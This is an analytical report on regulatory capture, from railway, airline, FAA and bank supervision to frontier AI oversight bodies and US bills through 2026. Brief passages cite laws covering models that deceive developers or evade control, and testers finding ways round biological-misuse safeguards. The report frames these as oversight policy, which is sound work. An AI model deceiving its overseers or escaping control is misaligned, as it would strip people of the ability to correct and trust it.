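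The budget test has its own weaknesses. Consumer groups were organised enough to give the Consumer Product Safety Commission some evidence of their own, so Weingast's model predicted little money for the commission's research. Stigler's model predicted the same, so the budget could not show which was right. Weingast turned to other signs, such as petitions for action. By July 1976 the commission had granted three of 11 petitions from consumer groups and six of 16 from industry. Consumers clearly had some influence, but the count does not show whose petitions mattered more. Weingast called his conclusions tentative. He also could not run the test on the early years of the railway and airline regulators, because budget records from before the Second World War were too poor.

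### Broader agencies and a different kind of capture

Moss and Carpenter observe that single-industry regulators became far less common as health, safety and environmental regulation grew. They think companies now put more effort into weakening rules than into obtaining rules that keep out rivals. They call this corrosive capture, which can include weak enforcement or a federal agency using its authority to block stricter state laws.

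The old kind of capture became rarer as single-industry agencies declined, but agencies took on new goals at the same time as wider scope, and the new goals could explain the change. Companies have little reason to seek out a regulator that makes them clean up pollution, however many industries it covers.

A comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, also suggests that the breadth of an agency's mandate does not decide whether it is captured. Cuéllar found that the Department of Agriculture, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were more independent of the industries they dealt with than the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives was of gun dealers, even though the bureau's mandate covers more than guns. He attributes the difference partly to the scientific expertise that the more independent agencies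 had built up. Four agencies are too few to prove the point, and they differ in many ways besides breadth, including how strongly voters feel about the issues they handle, such as guns.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a useful comparison with the Civil Aeronautics Board because both agencies oversaw the same airlines for two decades, the FAA for safety and the Board for fares and routes. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* explains that a 1958 law required the FAA to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Critics blamed this dual mandate after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board.

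Congress changed the mandate that October in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Air Commerce and Safety*, the act inserted "safety of" before "air commerce" in the heading of the section on promotion. The FAA then had a duty to promote the safety of air commerce instead of air commerce itself, although the section still required it to encourage civil aeronautics.

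The new wording did not end the FAA's close ties to the industry. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes how FAA officials let Southwest Airlines fly planes that broke a safety directive, some of them with fatigue cracks, and warned the airline about coming inspections. An inspector had apparently raised the problem in 2003, but nothing happened until 2007 because the FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline was close to its senior managers.

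Reiss also gives an example of close ties that probably made flying safer. Since 1975 the FAA has let airlines and their staff report safety problems without punishment, except in cases such as crimes. By one estimate, this produced about 900,000 reports, many of which the agency could not have got otherwise. The rate of fatal airline accidents has fallen sharply since the 1960s, though Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the fall. The reporting programme had published rules that applied to every airline taking part, whereas the favours Southwest received depended on one official and helped only that company.

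The FAA's relationship with Boeing shows how an agency can come to depend on a company for expertise. The agency has never had enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Under a system it adopted in 2005, approved manufacturers could choose those employees themselves. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. One of these planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

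A House committee's investigators concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that the FAA had supervised the company badly. An agency that borrows a company's experts is easier to deceive, though deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. Congress had changed the FAA's duty to promote aviation more than 20 years before the crashes, so rewording the mandate had not been enough. Later in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf.

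### Two supervisors for the same bank

Regulators are hard to compare fairly when they oversee different companies. Suppose federal supervisors rate banks accurately on a scale from 1, the best, to 5, and their banks average 2. State supervisors are half a point too generous, so they attract weaker banks, which deserve an average of 2.5. Both groups then receive an average rating of 2, and the state supervisors' generosity does not show in the ratings.

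*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by comparing state and federal supervisors' ratings of the same bank. After a 1994 law, these supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule did not depend on how a bank was doing if its last rating was 1 or 2. Any consistent difference between state and federal ratings from 1996 to 2010 should therefore have come from the supervisors, because the rules and the banks were the same.

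Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. During the federal turns, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. They did not make noticeably fewer new loans, so federal strictness does not seem to have cut off credit, at least in the short run. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, but this evidence is weaker because schedules do not determine which states have lenient supervisors.

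When unemployment in a state was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and federal supervisors was about 50% wider. State supervisors seem to have gone easy on banks partly to protect the local economy. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their supervision budget on training. States where many examiners moved into private finance were stricter, which is evidence against the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that skilled examiners supervise better and also find private jobs more easily.

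The abstract of a 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal and colleagues, attributed some of the differences between states to capture by the industry. The version published in 2014 instead reports no support for self-interest as the reason for state leniency. Even with an unusually good design, the study could measure leniency more easily than it could establish the motive.

The study offers only indirect evidence about scope, because the state and federal supervisors all examined banks. They differed in the geographic area they covered, their resources and whom they answered to. The closest lesson for a single-industry agency is that supervisors may be more lenient when the people they answer to depend on the companies being supervised. This leniency isn't necessarily capture, because saving local jobs is also in the public interest, even if it causes problems later.

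### What it takes to prove capture

None of the main cases clearly meets all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

| Case | Did the public lose? | Did policy favour the industry? | Did the industry intend and cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce Commission | Probably, though farmers may have gained at first | Yes, in later decades | Unproven |
| Civil Aeronautics Board | Yes, through higher fares | Yes, from about the 1950s | Unproven |
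| FAA and Southwest Airlines | Yes, through greater danger | Yes, in one office | Close ties, but these alone do not prove intent |
| State bank supervisors | Possibly, through more bank failures | Softer than federal supervisors | No sign of self-interest among examiners |

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven case of capture, though they find that proof of the airlines' intent "remains elusive". At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, testified that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the companies they regulated. In this case, he said, "the fault lies with the discretion the agency has". He was objecting to the vague wording of the Board's mandate, not its narrow scope.

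Researchers rarely have good evidence that a company intended to capture a regulator. Companies seldom write down such a plan, and lobbying against the public interest can produce the same letters and meeting notes as honest advice. Stigler therefore inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will always find a group to suspect of capture.

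Scholars long blamed established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more frequencies. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found no evidence that the broadcasters had put improper pressure on the commission. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

Shapiro proposes a looser test for cases where it is unclear whether an agency has failed the public. If the agency consistently adopts the policies its industry favours, people should presume it is captured until the agency or the industry shows that those policies were the best available under the agency's mandate. Shapiro argues that steady agreement between an agency and its industry is suspicious because most regulatory laws require as much protection as is reasonable, while companies usually want as little as possible.

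The choice between the tests depends on whether it is worse to flag an innocent agency or to miss a captured one. Suppose 20 of 100 agencies are captured and always adopt their industry's policies, while 30 of the other 80 do so because the industry is right or is the only source of information. Shapiro's presumption would flag all 20 captured agencies, but also 30 innocent ones. If researchers could prove intent in only four cases, the stricter test would flag no innocent agencies but miss 16 captured ones. A legislator deciding which agencies to investigate might reasonably use Shapiro's test, because an innocent agency can defend itself. For a researcher studying whether scope causes capture, the same test could make the comparison unreliable, because 30 of the 50 agencies flagged would be innocent.

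### When a few companies have most of the experts

Frontier AI meets two conditions that make capture more likely under these theories. Its few rich companies can organise easily, which Stigler's theory requires, and they employ most of the people who understand the technology, as in McCarty's account. The FAA's dependence on Boeing is a closer parallel than bank supervision, where examiners see many similar firms and can compare what they report.

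McCarty's work also explains why capture would be hard to detect. An honest AI regulator without its own experts might accept a developer's safety tests because it had nothing better. Outsiders who saw it keep agreeing with the industry might suspect a corrupt bargain. Punishing the officials or banning them from industry jobs would not help if the problem was that they could not check the tests. McCarty notes that relying on the industry may still be better for the public than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated.

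Widening the mandate would not help unless the added industries had experts who could check the developers' claims. Dividing the work among several agencies might not help either. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that separate regulators make secret deals harder, because no single agency has all the information. But Moss and Carpenter warn that where expertise is scarce, dividing regulators could leave each one more dependent on the industry.

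McCarty recommends that regulators have careers and training that do not depend on the companies they regulate. Agencies can also consult academics, although Luigi Zingales warns that industries may capture academic experts too. An AI regulator would therefore need its own permanent specialists, with enough access and computing power to repeat a developer's tests.

The bank study also points to a danger that expertise would not remove. The gap between state and federal supervisors was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger than average. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether this was because large banks pay more in fees, matter more to the economy or are harder to understand. All three could apply to AI developers. A national government that counted on a few of them for economic growth might treat them as a state treats its biggest banks, whether their regulator watched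 one industry or several.

### Testing scope with merged state agencies

Researchers could use the bank ratings to test directly whether an agency's scope affects capture. Some US states have a separate banking department, while others regulate banks together with insurers or other financial companies. New York merged its banking and insurance departments in 2011. Researchers could measure how much more lenient New York's supervisors were than federal ones before and after the merger, and compare the change with the change in states that kept separate departments. If single-industry agencies are easier to capture, the gap should have narrowed in New York and in other states that merged.

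They would have to check that the merger had not also changed the examiners' training or budget. They would also have to record whether the added industry's interests conflicted with the banks', because Macey's argument predicts little improvement if they did not. To tell capture from honest leniency, they could compare drafts of examination reports written before and after meetings with a bank, and check whether ratings improved when the bank had supplied no new facts.

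An AI overseer could also use planted faults to test the effect of expertise. It could randomly assign the altered models to teams that rely on the developer's staff and tests or to teams that rely on the overseer's own specialists, then compare how many faults each kind of team found. If the teams with specialists found many more, that would be a reason to spend money on specialists before debating how many industries the overseer should cover.

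## What existing AI oversight bodies show

Since 2023, several governments have created bodies to monitor frontier AI developers. Most have no statutory basis and can test a model only if its developer agrees. A few have legal powers, but gained them too recently to have much of a record to judge.

### What their founding texts cover

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast progress in AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding paper, assigned it to test advanced models, research their safety and share information, and said it was "not a regulator". In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it on serious risks "with security implications", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Ministers added that it would not focus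 on bias or freedom of speech. In practice "security" has been a broad category, since the institute has continued to fund research into how people can keep control of advanced AI.

In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. In his founding statement, he made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. CAISI does not regulate, so it is not a multiple-purpose regulator in Carrigan's sense, but it has a similar conflict because it looks for faults in the products of the same companies it defends abroad.

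The British and American examples both follow the words "such as", so neither list is closed. Nothing in these texts would stop either body from investigating a model that it caught deceiving its testers. Supporters of broad mandates want this flexibility, but a minister can also rewrite either text without a vote in the legislature.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission's AI Office a statutory mandate to supervise companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The act defines this risk loosely, as effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it must assess such models for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human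 control; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. Companies that don't sign must comply with the act in some other way. This arrangement avoids one drawback of statutory lists, because the Commission can have the code updated without amending the act.

California's list is more exact. Since January 2026, developers have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law names four kinds, three of which involve actual harm, for example after someone steals a model. The fourth is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to escape its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it. That is roughly the danger our imaginary AI tester could not address, so a list can cover a new hazard if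 its drafters have heard of it.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which was formed by merging the state's banking and insurance regulators.

### Washington from May to December 2026

CAISI began May in a strong position. It announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, and the government had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Its new director, Chris Fall, had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who held the job for four days.

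The announcement was soon taken down. A person familiar with the matter told Axios, for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, that CAISI had been told to remove it while the White House worked on an executive order. President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

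The order does not mention CAISI. It only requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

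The Journal also reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House in *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published results help other researchers and warn American companies about unsafe Chinese models.

The government also took its most forceful action in June, and it did not rely on a testing body's mandate. The White House directed Anthropic to shut off a new model, Fable 5, because officials feared that users could get round its safeguards. In PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar called this the first known case of its kind. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people seeking government jobs, adds that the Commerce Department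 used export controls that month to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Those controls had previously dealt mainly with hardware such as chips, so officials had again put an old power to a new use when a danger looked urgent.

Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head. The three agencies finished their framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House declined to comment on whether the framework would be made public. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when 28 advocacy groups asked Trump to release it.

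On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all three. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

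The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force that also used the new term (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the force. One vice chair, Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The first meeting did not cover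 any new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but the force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action".

In December the force and the six signatories agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to convene its board committee.

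The June order came closest in this sequence to a narrow mandate. Its threshold depended on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that was highly capable in biology but poor at hacking would not have qualified as a covered frontier model. Four months later the White House set up a second body whose first report would cover biology and loss of control as well. Critics of narrow mandates would expect this kind of gap. Supporters could answer that the government filled it within months without needing Congress, though it did so with a task force, a report and voluntary promises.

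### Tests that are still new

None of these bodies can be judged by its test results alone, because the science of testing frontier models is immature. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and the comment period closes in February 2027. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. CAISI published the draft 17 months after Lutnick told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and measuring uplift is one of the main ways to demonstrate them.

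Suppose a testing body gives 20 volunteers a model and 20 others only a search engine, then asks everyone to plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. Eight people with the model succeed, and four without it. If the model made no difference, a difference in success rates at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, that probability falls below 1%. A trial of that size takes months to organise, and the developer may have released a better model before it ends.

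Tests can also miss an ability that a model has. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer, the model may be unable to give one, or someone with more patience might have got it. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. The increase suggests that the developers' safeguards had improved. It is weaker evidence of the institute's own skill, since a less capable team would also have needed longer.

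An outsider who wants to judge a testing body therefore needs to see its methods and, ideally, repeat its tests. CAISI allowed some of this when it published detailed evaluations. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described it in November as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. NIST has, however, listed several CAISI publications since June, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and a joint assessment with the British institute. The model evaluations among these publications concern Chinese models, so they don't show the public how CAISI treats the American developers with which it has agreements.

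The classified testing under the June order is even harder to assess. Outsiders can see neither the work nor its results, which makes the tester a coping agency in Wilson's terms. A rival developer might have a reason to dispute the NSA's threshold but cannot do so without seeing the benchmark, so the outside check that Laffont and Tirole counted on is missing.

The figures that the state offices report will be ambiguous. If California receives 10 incident reports one year and 20 the next, models may have become more dangerous or companies more honest. The December deadlines are much easier to check, because an office only has to confirm that a company has an auditor on 31 December. Like a count of inspections, though, meeting a deadline is evidence of activity rather than safety. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date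 before anyone has learned whether its models are safe.

The EU AI Office may prove the easiest to judge. Companies that sign the code must send the office reports on their models' risks, and it can run its own evaluations. If a company's report missed a danger that later became public, auditors could ask whether the office had noticed it.

### Who can question them

On paper, all these bodies answer to a forum of the kind that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

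| Body | Legal basis | What it can demand from a developer | Main forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Nothing | Parliament, through the minister |
| CAISI | Commerce secretary's statement | Nothing | Congress, through the secretary |
| Classified testing | Executive order | Nothing | Congress, partly in secret |
| Super Intelligence Force | President's decision | Nothing new | The president, and Congress |
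| EU AI Office | AI Act | Information, access to models, changes to them | European Parliament and EU courts |
| California's emergency office | State law | Incident reports | State legislature |
| New York's new office | State law, from 2027 | Incident reports | State legislature |

Legislators can question an oversight body that has no statute, but getting answers can be harder. A British parliamentary committee can call the minister responsible for the AI Security Institute, and members of both US parties have written to the officials who control CAISI. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick in August why CAISI had lost two directors since April and why it could not publish some of its reports. Khanna set a deadline of 1 September, but a minority member cannot issue a subpoena. Trump's order also provides no route through the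 courts, because it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

Khanna's other complaint bears on whether exact wording restrains officials. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the unusually specific task of studying whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publishing the results. According to press reports that Khanna cites, CAISI left this subject out of what it published about the latest Chinese models. Officials could reply that publication was no longer appropriate, because the phrase gave them the same freedom that "may" would give a regulator in a statute.

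CAISI also has too many managers for any of them to be clearly accountable for it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run it about six months earlier. The administration was now planning to move three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, found that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI cleared a dangerous model, Lutnick and the White House could each blame the other. Tirole feared such confusion when several agencies share a task, and here it has arisen inside one small unit.

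Secrecy weakens accountability even where a forum exists to hold overseers to account. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its 27 co-signers accept that the government may have to withhold some details for national security, but they object to hiding the framework's standards and procedures, since the reviews could end in restrictions on public access to a model. The signers range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, so the demand is not partisan. Congressional intelligence committees can examine classified work, but other members of Congress and the researchers who advise them mostly cannot.

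California's legislators protected companies' secrets too. The public cannot obtain individual incident reports through the state's records law, but from 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary without naming companies. Legislators will be able to tell whether the office is receiving reports, but will have more trouble finding out whether it did anything useful with them. The office mainly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, so Wilson would have expected it to give AI reports only perfunctory attention.

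The EU AI Office answers to the most demanding forum, the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can ask the court to cancel the fine. But the court reviews only what developers bring to it. A member of the public who thinks the office has been too lenient would find it much harder to get a hearing, as in the United States. The Commission has had the power to fine only since 2 August 2026.

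### Access, staff and money

A body without legal powers has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their unreleased models, despite promises at a summit the previous November. Access improved, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. But it still depends on the companies' consent, and a developer could respond to an embarrassing publication by giving it less time with the next model.

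An advantage of voluntary access over compulsion is that companies may share more than a law could specify. The FAA's confidential reporting programme worked partly for this reason. But the airlines also faced an agency that could ground their planes, and neither CAISI nor the British institute has a comparable power. The EU AI Office does, because it can demand access to a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine. Meta declined to sign the code of practice in 2025, but it is still subject to the act.

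Both testing institutes run on public money, so the worry that fees make a regulator serve its funders doesn't apply to them. They are more dependent on developers for staff. Several of the British institute's technical leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Burns's dismissal from CAISI shows the drawback of turning such people away. Khanna writes that many people attribute the dismissal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Whatever the reason, the government lost a respected specialist, and CAISI had no permanent director for much of the following seven months.

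CAISI also relies on companies for some of its tools. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI. Meta, a frontier developer and signatory of the accord, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so government agencies may end up judging Meta's models with a test from a company it partly owns. Meta's stake doesn't make the test a bad one, and other researchers can examine it if Scale publishes enough detail.

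The accord goes further and lets each company choose its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims already rest entirely on tests by developers or by outside firms they select. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A government body could reduce this problem by assigning auditors to companies or by checking a sample of their work, but the published commitments include neither.

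### Signs of industry influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry might be capturing US regulation. The interviews took place before most AI oversight bodies existed in their present form. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned their control of information.

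The study reports the opinions of 17 people, so it cannot show how common a practice is or whether it changed any policy. It is useful as a list of places to look. It also fits McCarty's account, because several of the channels work through expertise and do not require bribes.

More direct evidence of access has emerged since then. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will write the report that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned. Horizon notes that the council's co-chair is David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, and that its members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang also signed the accord, so the council advising the government on the dangers of frontier AI includes an executive whose company has promised to control those dangers and earns most of its revenue from selling chips to AI data centres. Companies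 have also put money into elections. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the campaign group Leading the Future with more than $100 million. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safety rules.

The policy has often suited the industry. Trump's June order denies officials any authority to create compulsory licences, and an earlier draft would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. The coalition also warns in its letter that if only the largest companies know the government's testing framework, they can prepare for it while smaller developers cannot. That would raise a barrier to entry of the sort Stigler thought industries wanted most.

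This evidence falls well short of proving capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. It shows that companies had access and that some decisions favoured them, but not that their efforts caused those decisions. Trump had opposed strict AI rules for his own reasons. Some evidence also points against capture. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others in the industry publicly urged the government to keep CAISI at the centre of testing, but the June order did the opposite. A captured government would probably not have forced Anthropic to disable a new product, unless it was serving Anthropic's rivals. The industry's interest is also harder to define here than it was for the railways, because the companies disagree about how strict the rules should be.

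### Elections, appointments and wording

CAISI offers a small test of how much a mandate's wording matters. Lutnick's founding statement has stood since June 2025. Under it, CAISI expanded its testing agreements in May 2026, went quiet in June, published assessments of Chinese models over the summer and began to lose senior staff to the White House in the autumn. Because the wording stayed the same, these changes are better explained by who was in charge and what worried them. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with alarming hacking ability, had drawn the Treasury and the White House into AI oversight. Horizon remarks that few people would have predicted the Treasury's role six months earlier.

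Larger changes followed elections. The British and American institutes both began under governments that stressed safety, and the governments that succeeded them renamed both institutes within five months of each other in 2025. In Britain the new name came with a new emphasis on crime and national security, but the institute kept its staff and continued to test models. In the United States the change of government mattered more than the change of name, and the new administration then reversed itself at least twice. The two announcements of the new names were rather alike, and a reader could not have guessed from them how differently the two bodies would fare.

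Wording may still matter when a mandate is set by law, which neither of these texts is. A president can legally ignore a Commerce secretary's statement, but an official who ignored a statutory duty to test could end up in court. Bodies with statutory mandates are a better test, but they have only a short record so far. Statutes can also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, though it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and the debate was public.

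California and New York should offer the fairest comparison. From 2027, the same developers will have to report similar incidents to both states, under different deadlines. California's agency is used to handling disasters, while New York's is used to supervising large, well-advised companies. If New York's office asks harder questions about the same incident, differences in the laws' definitions probably won't explain it.

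## How the proposed US regulators would fare

None of the three main bills to regulate frontier developers had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, has a short and fairly exact list of hazards, which would help Congress and the courts check the regulator's work. However, it leaves much of the testing to private firms that the developers hire. The MONITOR Act would give officials more control over new models, and so more chances to favour or punish particular companies. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, so officials would depend less on what developers chose to tell them.

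### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would override fewer. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it would displace new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk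 disclosures for frontier models, but would mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, and with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

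| Proposal | Stage | Main controls | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Introduced | Incident reports, hired verifiers, temporary emergency orders | No new ones on three subjects |
| FRONTIER, November revision | Revised by Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Allowed |
| MONITOR | Introduced | Government approval before release | Allowed |
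| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Evaluators inside companies, liability, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Allowed |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced their outline in November. The outline calls for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs said that AI threatens public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, among other things, and that the bill was "built to adapt as the technology changes". These are the aims of a broad mandate, though Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the wording.

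The draft's most unusual power would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but officials would find it hard to apply consistently. Suppose a new model raises the best score on one test from 50% to 60%, and on another from 10% to 60%. Capabilities have grown by a fifth on the first test and sixfold on the second, so the regulator's choice of test would largely decide whether the developer had broken the limit. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start.

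### The July FRONTIER text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk by both scale and conduct. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

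- help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources would not;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The list has no catch-all clause, although "evade the control" could cover many unforeseen dangers. The words "single incident" exclude some large harms. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unconnected thefts, it would take $2 billion in total, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The sponsors seem to have added this limit on purpose, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not have it.

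Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could narrow its coverage but not widen it. This is strong protection against mission creep, but it could become a serious weakness if training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ after three years, and the regulator would have no authority over it until Congress amended the law.

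The standard for judging models is much vaguer than the closed list of hazards, and it leaves as much room for judgment as the nuclear regulator's "adequate protection". A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 4% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $4 billion, so it passes. If the chance were 6%, the expected harm would be $6 billion and it would fail. Nobody can yet measure such a small difference in the risk of something that has never happened. The standard also allows more danger from more useful models, which many people would reject if the danger fell on strangers.

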